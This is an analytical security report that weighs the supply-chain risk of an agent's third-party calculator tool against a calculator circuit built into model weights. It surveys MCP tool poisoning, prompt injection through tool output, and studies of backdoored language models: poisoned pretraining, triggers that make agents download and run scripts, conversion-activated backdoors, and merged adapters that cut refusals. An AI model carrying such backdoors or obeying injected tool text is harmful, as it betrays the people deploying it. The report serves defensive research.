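It can be hard to find out who controls a remote server. UpGuard looked at the servers for GitHub on the marketplace Smithery and found that the most popular one ran code from the personal account of a user named GigaChatTester. Anyone who took over that account could have changed a tool that many developers use. The firm OX Security points out in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that an operator can also run code that differs from the published version. OX checked 5,095 host names behind 15,465 listed servers, and 2.3% of them no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every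 agent still configured to use the domain.

### How common are bad tools?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what share of tools are malicious. OSV records individual packages, and the largest studies of MCP servers mostly count flaws in non-malicious software.

OSV's identifiers give a rough idea of how many malicious packages it records. The entry for postmark-mcp, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September 2025, nine days after the malicious version came out. If the numbers run in sequence, the database had already gained more than 47,000 entries that year. The entry for the fake GitHub server, from June 2026, is number 5479. The difference probably reflects how entries reach the database more than how active attackers were. The entries cover ordinary packages as well as agent tools, so they can't show what share of agent tools is malicious.

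Li and Gao come closer to giving a rate. They wrote a program that checks servers for exploitable code flaws and misleading descriptions, and ran it on servers from four registries, which together listed 52,539. It found 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions, or about 1.6% and 0.03% of the listings.

In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 running remote servers with a program that sent them requests and examined their answers. The program flagged 47 of them (11%) for tool poisoning and 22 for prompt injection through their output. 380 servers did not use OAuth, the standard way to control access to such services, although some of these had a simpler check.

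The 0.03% and 11% figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. Padilla's test for poisoning looked for suspicious phrases in descriptions, tools that changed without notice, and servers that an outsider might manipulate, so many of the 47 may have honest owners. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities from the whole study to maintainers. The study left out local servers, the kind the invoice company would install, so Li and Gao's older figures are the better guide to those.

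Official records include only a small share of these flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, and confirmed only 24 as genuine MCP vulnerabilities as of February 2026. Li and Gao's count of 833 faulty servers used data collected more than half a year earlier. Publication delays explain some of the gap. When Padilla's study appeared, 49 of the 68 vulnerabilities were still confidential to give maintainers time to fix them. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its entry for the Context7 flaw, *CVE-2026-75130*, in August, five months after the disclosure.

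Other cases never pass through the channels people monitor. The fake exchange servers ran directly from a copied GitHub project, so scanners that watch package registries could not detect them. Recorded incidents can also be misclassified. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports an attack that lasted four months, but its AI-written assessment classifies the attack as a hazard that had not yet caused harm.

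The records may also miss attacks in which a tool returns false results, the kind that matters most for a calculator. None of the incidents above was of this kind. If a compromised calculator returned a wrong total once in a thousand times, the error would be hard to distinguish from a bug or from the model copying a number wrongly.

### Which attacks would a move have prevented?

A move into the weights can only replace a tool that does pure computation. The table applies that test to the nine incidents.

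| Incident | What the tool or package was for | Could weights have replaced it? |
|---|---|---|
| npm account takeover, September 2025 | General libraries inside many servers | Only in servers that purely compute |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Sending e-mail | No |
| Oura clone, February 2026 | Reading a user's health data | No |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Imitations of a coding agent and developers' libraries | No |
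| Context7 flaw, March 2026 | Fetching current documentation | No |
| mcp-server-github, June 2026 | Access to GitHub | No |
| FakeGit, July 2026 | Many connectors to outside services, some parsers | For some of the lures |
| Mittwald, November 2026 | Managing hosting accounts | No |
| Fake exchange servers, November 2026 | Looking up trading activity | No |

In seven of the nine cases, the function needed access to something outside the model or belonged to a developer's other software. This doesn't prove that computational tools are safer. They make up only about 13% of public tools by Stein's count, so if attackers chose targets at random, only about one of nine incidents would involve a computational tool. Attackers also have reason to imitate tools that handle mail or money, because the people who install them have something worth stealing.

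FakeGit is the best evidence for moving computation into model weights. Island gives download counts for three FakeGit lures. Two of these posed as parsers, one for web pages and one for job applicants' résumés, and together those two had about 270,000 downloads. Parsing a web page is pure computation, so a developer whose model could already do it reliably would not have needed to search for a parser. But the malware ran before any parsing, and the same developer might have downloaded a different lure later. Nearly two-thirds of FakeGit's MCP servers posed as connectors to databases, cloud services and similar systems, which weights cannot replace.

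The benefit therefore depends on what other tools the agent uses. If the calculator is the only outside program, moving it into the weights closes most of the attack routes in this section. But the invoice company's agent probably also needs tools to read mail and make payments. Removing the calculator would leave it with one fewer third-party package, but it would still have the mail and payment tools, which are the kind attackers have mostly imitated so far.

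## Assessing attacks on model weights

If the invoice company replaces its calculator package with weights, it downloads a model from a registry instead of a program. The download could contain malicious code that attacks the computer, as the infected tool packages did. Or the file could load normally, but the weights could make the model write harmful text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes between these two threats, and describes a poisoned model as one that has learned to do something malicious when its input contains a trigger phrase.

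Security companies often use the word "backdoor" for both malicious code shipped with a model and harmful weights, so a report about backdoored models may describe ordinary malware. The two need different defences. A company can avoid most malicious code by choosing a safe file format and refusing to run extra scripts, but harmful weights work equally well in any format.

### Malicious code in and around model files

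A model file only needs to hold numbers, but some formats can also hold instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. The best known is pickle, a general format for saving Python data. SafeTensors stores only weights and prevents code execution by design, according to Ali and Case (2026) in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious test models in another risky format, Skops. None of the three scanners that checked them on Hugging Face raised an alarm.

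A model download usually includes files besides the weights. One is the chat template, a short script that puts the user's messages into the format the model expects. Someone who altered it could add instructions to every request without changing the weights. Another is the loader, the program that reads the weights and starts the model.

In a large incident in May 2026, attackers used a loader script to spread malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its documentation almost word for word. Users who followed its instructions ran the loader, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though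 HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated the download count. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated.

The weights played no part in this attack, and the same script could have come with any other kind of download. A company that used Sah's memory-saving loader would have to trust it like any other program.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers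 mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. The backdoor worked about equally well in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

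Making a model produce gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor and whether it would survive later training. They trained three models on web text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address.

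The table shows the share of test prompts for which the agent produced that command in at least one of 32 attempts. One trigger was ordinary text that could appear in the user's own request, and the other was an odd string that an attacker would have to insert into the agent's input.

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Odd string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
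| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look stronger than a single attempt would. The measure is reasonable for an agent that runs all day, since an attacker may need only one success. The upward trend with model size is more worrying, because commercial models are far larger than the ones tested.

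However, the two studies together do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. The 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiment was about 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500, with the odd string as the trigger, the largest agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not try such small amounts with the ordinary trigger, which might have done better.

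An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page would end up in that data. They inserted text into archived pages, rather than posting on real sites, and ran the pages through a public data-cleaning system. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13%.

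At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Placing 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million pages. An attacker who knew which sites a developer favours could presumably succeed with fewer, but the powerful attack on agents still looks much harder than the gibberish attack.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text, but their results suggest the opposite effect of model size. Their poison had no trigger and promoted one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before instruction training, a poisoning rate of 0.1% shifted models of every size towards the favoured company by 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean instruction training, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model (65 million weights) and 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion).

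The two studies may not conflict. Clean training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could erase a general preference, but it never includes the secret trigger, so it puts little pressure on the model to unlearn its response to that trigger. The model sizes they tested also barely overlap. For a company worried about hidden triggers, Hu and colleagues' result is more relevant, and it gives no reason to think that a larger model is safer.

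### Poisoned fine-tunes and adapters

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the Llama tests, the poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned on clean data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), summarising earlier research, puts the number of poisoned examples needed in the tens.

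These numbers are most useful to a company that fine-tunes a model itself on data from contractors or the public, because one malicious contributor could be enough to poison the model. They are less useful to someone who downloads a finished fine-tune, because a malicious supplier controls all of the training data and can add as many poisoned examples as necessary. The same is true for someone who downloads an adapter, including one that Program-as-Weights produces.

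*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that when a model passes through many parties, each has a chance to introduce harmful behaviour. This is common on Hugging Face, where over 40% of the models that others build on are already fine-tunes. The paper also mentions thousands of text models there that have been fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Their publishers generally advertise this, but a publisher who wanted to hide a change would need no additional access.

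### The compiler

A compiled circuit has an advantage over a fine-tune because it has no training data to poison. But whoever controls the compiler controls the weights it produces. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to every program it compiled, including new versions of itself. The backdoor was only in the compiler, so reading the source code of those programs would not have revealed it. Semgrep applies the argument to models that inherit behaviour from earlier models, but it is an even better fit for compilers that write weights.

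How serious this is depends on the kind of compiler. Sah's compiler is a conventional program that a suspicious user could read. The compiler in Program-as-Weights is a pair of language models, so an attacker could also poison its training data. Corrupting that compiler could affect the adapters of everyone who used the service. None of the incidents in this section involved either kind of compiler, but both are so new that attackers have had little reason to target them.

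### Changes to a finished model

Someone can change a model's behaviour by editing its weights directly, without retraining it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares backdoors learned from poisoned examples with one that the researchers wrote directly into the finished weights. Sah's calculator is a benign example of such an edit, since it leaves the rest of the model almost unchanged and does nothing until a suitable sum appears. An attacker with the same skills could aim for the same properties.

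Many users then run a copy of the model converted to lower precision, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The conversion slightly changes nearly every weight. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* (Verma and Patel) lists conversion among the points where a backdoor can enter. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that a model can behave normally at full precision and harmfully after conversion, so a test of the original is weak evidence about the copy.

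The original developer often doesn't know the person who makes the copy. HiddenLayer found six more repositories that carried almost the same malicious loader as the fake OpenAI release. Five had names containing "GGUF", a format commonly used for lower-precision copies. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer also found a way to impersonate the official service that converts Hugging Face models to SafeTensors, which would have let an attacker replace users' models.

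An attacker can also swap the file after its owner has uploaded it. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* demonstrates this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models. VPN Central's *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Could Let Attackers Hijack Machine Learning Model* reports that Google's service read each file about 2.5 seconds after upload and that the researchers replaced it in about 1.4 seconds. Their replacement contained malicious code, but they could have substituted altered weights in the same way.

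### Hijacked names and accounts

Whoever controls a publisher's account on a registry can replace the model for everyone who downloads it later. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and upload a new model at the old address. Li and Gao found a similar problem in MCP server listings that link to abandoned GitHub names.

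The takeover of an account name is easiest to miss after one company buys another. The buyer moves the models to its own account, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so customers' software keeps working and nobody updates it. If the buyer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and the same software silently downloads the attacker's model.

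Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model containing malicious code, and gained access to the environment where the platform ran it. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. They don't report that any criminal has used the method. They told Google in February 2025, and it now checks daily for models without an owner.

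### Faults in memory

All of the routes so far change a file. An attacker can also change the weights while the model is running, by disturbing the memory chips so that a stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or back. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto did this on an Nvidia graphics card, in an attack called GPUHammer. A single flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

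Checking the file's hash would not detect this attack, since the copy on disk stays intact. But an attacker has to run a program on the same graphics card, which is mainly a danger on shared cloud machines, and error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips. In the experiment, the attack also made the model get nearly everything wrong rather than produce outputs the attacker chose. A company would soon notice that, so this looks more like sabotage than a way to falsify one invoice.

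### What the scanners have counted

Nearly all public counts of malicious models concern code. The largest is in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, which reports that the company's scans of Hugging Face had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Protect AI flags any file that can execute code, whatever the purpose, so most of these models may be harmless. An earlier Protect AI article counted 3,354 models that could run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe.

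Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. Verma and Patel cite the security firm JFrog's count of 400 models with malicious code. Ali and Case cite MalHug, a research tool that identified 91.

Ali and Case's own study is the most informative, because they ran each model and recorded what it did to the computer. They examined 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They describe only two as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It was presented as a language model that needs about 300 MB of weights, but its file was only 10.2 kB, and it had 108 downloads in three days. The other was presented as an adapter and sent information about the user's system to outside servers.

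| Count | Models examined | Models flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025: anything unsafe or suspicious | 1.41 million | 51,700 | 3.7% |
| Protect AI, earlier: can run arbitrary code | over 400,000 | 3,354 | 0.8% |
| JFrog, from Verma and Patel: malicious code | over 1 million | 400 | 0.04% |
| Ali and Case, 2026: harmful action on Hugging Face | 105,000 | 41 | 0.04% |
| MalHug, from Ali and Case: malicious code | over 705,000 | 91 | 0.01% |

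The shares differ by a factor of several hundred, probably mostly because the definitions differ. Ali and Case also ran four other scanners on 10,000 of their models. The scanners flagged 565, but a manual check found that only eight were malicious. JFrog also gives an example of a false alarm, a harmless test model labeled "Unsafe". But Ali and Case's system caught only five of those eight malicious models, so 41 is probably an undercount. A fair estimate seems to be that about one model in a few thousand on Hugging Face contains malicious code, and many of those may be tests by security researchers.

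### Has anyone found a learned backdoor in use?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a learned backdoor in a model in real use. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. That statement doesn't cover obscure fine-tunes and adapters, or companies' private models, about which the public knows even less.

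Articles that suggest attacks on model weights have happened in the wild tend to cite other kinds of attack or research demonstrations. Synacktiv, a security firm, warns about models that wait for a secret trigger, but its real example is a malicious pickle file that attacks the computer that loads it. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that such attacks have already happened in the wild, but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a model that stated a falsehood they had chosen. Verma and Patel's list of real-world cases includes a 2023 entry about poisoned models in cloud storage, but they name no affected model or victim, and the entry appears to describe a research exercise.

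The lack of cases could mean that attackers rarely use learned backdoors, or that nobody notices when they do. Attackers have easier options, such as the fake OpenAI repository, which could steal passwords as soon as somebody ran the script. A learned backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the victim gives the model access to something valuable and the trigger then appears. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who themselves work on defences against poisoning, consider the research literature out of step with the threats that matter in practice.

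But people would probably miss such a backdoor. Microsoft notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models with four billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The scanners behind the counts above look for dangerous code, and a learned backdoor in a SafeTensors file contains none. Casper and colleagues add that it is hard to track where open models go or what people use them for, which makes it less likely that anyone would connect scattered failures to one download.

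Which explanation is more convincing depends on what the backdoor does. An agent that downloads and runs an attacker's script leaves traces that a company's security staff can find, such as a connection to an unknown address. If that happened often, somebody would probably have traced it to a model by now, so such attacks are likely to be rare. A backdoor that only changes an answer leaves no such traces. If the invoice company's checkpoint gave wrong totals for one supplier, the staff would probably mistake them for Granite's usual errors.

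## Comparing the attack surface before and after the move

In the invoice example, nine outside parties can alter the total while the company uses the calculator package, and eight can if it switches to a stranger's checkpoint with the circuit built in. The table leaves out the company's own staff and hardware, which are the same in both versions.

| Party | What it controls | After the move |
|---|---|---|
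| Suppliers | The invoices that the agent reads | Kept |
| Developers of the agent's software | The program that passes text between the model and its tools | Kept |
| Authors of the agent's other tools | Their descriptions and results, which the model also reads | Kept |
| IBM | Granite's original weights and chat template | Kept |
| Hugging Face | The model download | Kept |
| Developers of the program that runs the model | How the computer carries out the model's calculations | Kept |
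| The calculator's author | The package and its description | Removed |
| Maintainers of the calculator's libraries | Code that the package loads | Removed |
| PyPI | The package download | Removed |
| The compiler's author | The compiler, and the memory-saving loader if the company uses it | Added |
| Publisher of the modified checkpoint | Every weight in the file | Added |

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six national cyber agencies wrote together, warns that every component of an agent widens its attack surface. By that standard, version B is slightly better. But the parties it seems to remove may still supply other parts of the agent. The program that runs the model may come from PyPI, and the agent's other tools may use the same protocol library as the calculator.

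Some of the parties that remain after the move also gain influence over the arithmetic. Sah found that converting the circuit's own weights to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers in the ordinary way makes it fail. The circuit also may not stay properly inactive if the software running the model uses certain shortcuts for faster, less exact calculation. Someone trying to make the model smaller or faster could therefore spoil the company's totals by accident. Neither change would affect a separate calculator.

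For a mail tool, the move increases the number of parties the company has to trust. Suppose the company has a package that drafts payment reminders and sends them. An adapter could take over the drafting, but the sending has to stay outside the model. The company would still depend on the package's author, libraries and registry, and would now also depend on the adapter's maker. The package's author would no longer control the first draft, but every message would still pass through the author's code, which could change it or, as postmark-mcp did, copy it to somebody else. The move would remove a party only if the drafts had previously come from a separate service.

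### Isolation

A sandbox is a set of limits the operating system places on a program, such as which folders it can open and whether it can use the network. A calculator needs almost no access to files or the network, so the company can block nearly all of it. A malicious calculator in a sandbox could still return a false total or a hidden instruction, but it could not read the company's files.

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested sandboxes on real MCP servers and looked for non-malicious tools that an attacker could misuse to open files unrelated to the tools' purpose. One was Anthropic's Git server, which manages versions of a software project. Its function for adding files to a project also accepted files from elsewhere on the computer, such as a private SSH key, and another function then displayed the contents. Anthropic has fixed this.

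For each suspected flaw, the researchers usually planted a fake password outside the folders that the tool needed. They then checked that the attack exposed the password without a sandbox, and that inside a sandbox the attack failed while the tool still did its normal job. They confirmed 150 flaws this way, which shows that a sandbox can block many such attacks without breaking the tool. The study can't show how often sandboxes fail, because a flaw only counted as confirmed if the sandbox stopped the attack.

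Nobody can put a sandbox around one function in a model's weights. The circuit and the rest of Granite run as a single program, so the operating system cannot give them different permissions. Chawla and Dhiman designed the story generator they added to Qwen to cancel the output of Qwen's original layers while it writes a story, and no boundary inside the model would have prevented it from doing so.

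The company could still isolate the whole model, for example by running a second copy of Granite that has the circuit but no tools, and sending it only sums. That would limit the harm a bad checkpoint could do. But the computation would then be back in an external tool, which would take up several gigabytes to do the work of a tiny package.

### The case for small, separate tools

The standard security argument for separate tools is least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs for its job. A calculator, for example, has one known job, so its owner can list the access it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers least privilege necessary for defending agents but hard to apply to a language model, because the model "represents all possible programs at once".

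The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends minimum permissions, separate agents for different functions, isolation to limit the damage from a failure, and an approved list of tools and versions. On this view, the calculator should stay a separate program and lose its unnecessary permissions.

One objection is that few people run tools this way. Huang and colleagues point out that approving a tool call does not reduce the broad permissions that a local server starts with. They also classified 4,806 servers by purpose and found that 787 could handle files although their main purpose was something else. Many of these probably have a good reason, such as saving their settings, so the count is only a rough sign of excess access.

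The evidence on databases is stronger. *MAP* (2026) compared the permissions that 254 database servers request with the operations in their code. It found that 207 (81.5%) request more than they appear to need, and 47 explicitly request full administrative access. In one demonstration, a server meant only to read data had an administrator's login. Manipulated text caused the agent to choose an administrative command, and the database deleted a table of users' names and e-mail addresses.

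Agents themselves often have the same weakness. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that in the local agents it describes, every stage runs with the user's full privileges, so nothing stops a fault in one component from spreading to the others.

The reply describes current practice accurately, but it is a weak argument for moving the calculator, because a company that can install a modified checkpoint can probably also run a calculator in a sandbox. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad access, and approves payments. Removing the tool would have closed that route, but narrower permissions for the agent would have limited the damage from any compromised tool or a compromised model.

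Removing the calculator improves security for a company that will never set up a sandbox, but a better-organised company can get most of the same benefit by sandboxing the calculator, without changing its model.

### One file for many jobs

If the calculator fails inside a sandbox, the company gets wrong sums, but a malicious checkpoint can make several tasks go wrong together, because the model that adds the invoices may also read the mail, choose the tools and draft the payments.

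A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that someone in the calculator's supply chain is malicious or compromised, and L the loss that person could cause. Let q and M be the same quantities for the people who modified the checkpoint. Leaving aside the risks that both versions share, the move lowers the expected loss only if

q × M < p × L.

Suppose a sandboxed calculator could cost the company $10,000 through false totals, while a malicious model with access to payments could cost it $500,000. For the move to reduce the expected loss, the people behind the model would have to be less than one-fiftieth as likely to cause harm as those behind the calculator. Without a sandbox, the calculator could perhaps do as much damage as the model, and the company would have to decide whom it trusts more. These dollar figures are illustrative, and there are no good estimates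 of either probability. But the company can limit the possible loss from the calculator by sandboxing it, and from the model by restricting what the agent may do.

A fault in a popular checkpoint also reaches many companies at once. The same is true of popular software libraries, as the npm account takeover showed, so wide use alone is not a reason to prefer tools. However, having more users might make it more likely that someone notices a fault, at least if it appears in ordinary use.

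Version B also loses a useful cross-check. In version A, the company can log what the calculator received and returned, then compare that record with the total in the agent's answer. If the log contains 834805 and the answer gives a different total, the model made a mistake or changed the number. In version B, the model produces both the sum and the answer. The company could check the total with a separate program, but it would then be using an external calculator again.

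### Text from outside

One clear security advantage of moving a function into the weights is that it no longer returns third-party text. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that persuasive tool descriptions can make agents choose a tool more often. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that tools called one after another share the same model input, so the output of one can influence how the agent uses the next. The agents it studied had no deliberate policy to prevent this.

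Sah's circuit has no description for the model to read and outputs only a number, so if it is built honestly, it gives outsiders no new way to insert instructions. It also avoids a risk that the company might miss with an external calculator, whose author can change the description after the company has inspected the tool.

The protection doesn't cover a malicious checkpoint. An attacker who wrote its weights doesn't need to send the model an instruction, because the weights already determine what the model does.

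A company can close most of this channel without moving the calculation. Huang and colleagues note that an MCP tool's definition can specify the form of its output. If the agent's software rejects every reply that is not a whole number, a malicious calculator can still return a wrong total but cannot add an instruction to it. The company would also have to replace the package's description of the tool with its own. These changes are small for a calculator but much harder for a tool that fetches web pages, which has to return text the company cannot predict and cannot be moved into the weights either.

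### How far Sah's claim goes

When Sah argues that running outside code "expands the attack surface," he means arbitrary Python code or shell commands that a model runs on the host machine. Sah proposes a "verified" circuit instead.

Sah's argument is convincing when the circuit is compared with a general code tool. A tool that runs any program the model writes can do whatever its permissions allow, so an instruction hidden in an invoice could lead to a harmful program. The circuit can only calculate. But the company's package accepts arithmetic expressions, and a well-written calculator would reject anything else. The argument is weaker against such a tool, especially if it runs in a sandbox. If the agent needs to run code for other work, the company will keep the code tool anyway, and the circuit will do little to reduce the attack surface.

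The argument also depends on what "verified" means. Sah derives a limit on rounding errors that guarantees the circuit carries digits correctly at 32-bit precision. The limit is too loose to guarantee this in the 16-bit format these models normally use, so the evidence for that format comes from tests. Sah adds that the paper's scripts check constants and particular cases, and are not a formal proof by computer. This work also covers only Sah's own circuit. A stranger who publishes a Granite checkpoint with "a verified calculator" could have added something else as well.

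A circuit from a trustworthy source can remove the need for outside code. This is consistent with Sah's warning that harmful circuits can lie dormant in the weights, because the warning applies to modified checkpoints from unknown sources, which can contain functions that ordinary use does not reveal.

### Separate adapters and merged weights

How much the company has to trust the new supplier also depends on how the function is delivered. If an adapter comes in its own file, the company can test, replace or delete it and still keep its original copy of the base model. But once someone has merged the adapter into the base model's weights, the company receives a single checkpoint and cannot easily separate the adapter's changes from the original weights. People commonly download adapters, merge them and use the result with little more than a quick check, according to *Token-Level Generalization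 in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026).

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, show why the separate files are useful. They applied two basic checks to public adapters, testing whether each was made for the exact base model in question and whether it changed that model by more than a trivial amount. Only 7.5% of a random sample of 80 passed.

The researchers then measured the effect of merging a bad adapter with good ones. A simple merge that included an adapter made for an earlier version of Llama lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 21.7 percentage points. After they removed the adapters that failed their checks, the loss was 9.2 points. They could trace nearly all of the difference to the adapter made for the wrong model because they had every adapter as a separate file. Somebody with only the merged checkpoint would have seen that the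 model was bad at mathematics, but not which adapter was responsible.

These were ordinary mistakes, and Aharon and colleagues say their checks would not catch a backdoor. A deliberate attack can be harder to notice than a bad adapter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which merging a harmful adapter into a model changed its accuracy on the intended task by at most about one percentage point, but cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from at least 98% to about 10%.

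Storing an adapter in a separate file helps before and after use, but doesn't isolate it while it is running. Once loaded, it can affect everything the model writes. The mail-sorting adapter from Program-as-Weights is safer in this respect because it runs on its own small model, which makes it effectively an external tool made of weights. If that model has no tools, and the company accepts only the labels "invoice", "reminder" and "other", a malicious adapter can do little more than sort the mail wrongly.

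Sah's circuit is available in merged and separate forms. With the merged form, the company downloads a complete checkpoint and trusts its publisher with every weight. With the separate form, it can download Granite directly from IBM and add the circuit as a small file, but it also has to run Sah's loader. The separate form seems the better choice unless a rule forbids the extra program, because the company keeps IBM's original weights and can remove the much smaller addition.

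### When the attack surface shrinks, moves or grows

The number of parties depends mainly on who puts the circuit into the model and whether the company uninstalls the calculator.

| Arrangement | Parties that can alter the total | New parties that can affect everything the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator package (version A) | 9 | None |
| IBM builds in its own circuit, calculator removed | 6 | None |
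| The company adds the circuit with Sah's compiler, calculator removed | 7 | The compiler's author |
| A stranger's checkpoint, calculator removed (version B) | 8 | The compiler's author and the publisher |
| A stranger's checkpoint, calculator kept | 11 | The compiler's author and the publisher |

The attack surface clearly shrinks if IBM supplies the circuit, since the company loses three suppliers and adds none. The next best option is for the company to compile the circuit itself, if it has good reason to trust the compiler. Both options help most if the old calculator ran without a sandbox or was really a general code tool.

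If the company uses a stranger's checkpoint, the attack surface mostly relocates. The number of parties falls by only one, and the checkpoint's publisher gains influence over all of the agent's work. The company is probably worse off if the calculator was already in a sandbox. If the calculator could open every file on the machine, the comparison is closer and depends on how much the agent is allowed to do.

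The attack surface grows if the calculator stays installed, which is likely because of the circuit's limits. The standard version accepts numbers of up to six digits, so with amounts in cents it cannot add to a running total of $10,000 or more, or add an invoice that large. The three invoices in the example total $8,348.05. If a fourth invoice of $1,651.95 followed, the circuit could calculate the new total of $10,000 but could not add anything to it. Without the calculator, the ordinary model, which gets most sums wrong, would have to calculate the next total.

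An eight-digit version would raise the limit to $999,999.99, which may be enough for a small company. But either the model or ordinary code would still have to remove the dollar signs, commas and decimal points before the circuit starts. The model may make mistakes doing this. Ordinary code could also add the amounts with one more line, so the company would not need the circuit.

If a company keeps the calculator for the remaining cases, its agent can compute a total in two ways, and the invoice determines which one it uses. A supplier who knew the limit could make the agent use the old calculator by sending a bill for $10,000. The company would then have to secure both the package and the checkpoint, even though most of its invoices might use only one of them.

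## Auditing tool code and auditing weights

The company wants to know whether the calculator package or the Granite checkpoint with the circuit does anything besides its job. A programmer could read the package's code in a few minutes. The checkpoint contains 7.23 billion numbers in its ordinary form, and a person would learn nothing from reading them. Code reviewers have established ways to check packages, and researchers have measured their scanners on thousands of them. The methods for checking weights are newer, and most of the measurements date from 2026.

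### Reviewing a package

A reviewer starts by checking the source code, including any installation scripts, for things a calculator doesn't need to do, such as contacting a website. When a new version appears, the reviewer compares it with the previous one. The single line that made postmark-mcp malicious would be much easier to spot in this comparison than in a full reading. The reviewer can also run the package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This only shows what the program did during that run, whereas reading the source can also reveal suspicious code that didn't run.

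The libraries that the package loads need the same treatment. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that installing the average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 packages by other people. Few companies will read that much code after every update, so most leave at least part of the work to a scanner.

### How accurate code scanners are

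Guo and colleagues ran 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The table shows five of the scanners. The false alarm rates are calculated from the study's reported precision and recall.

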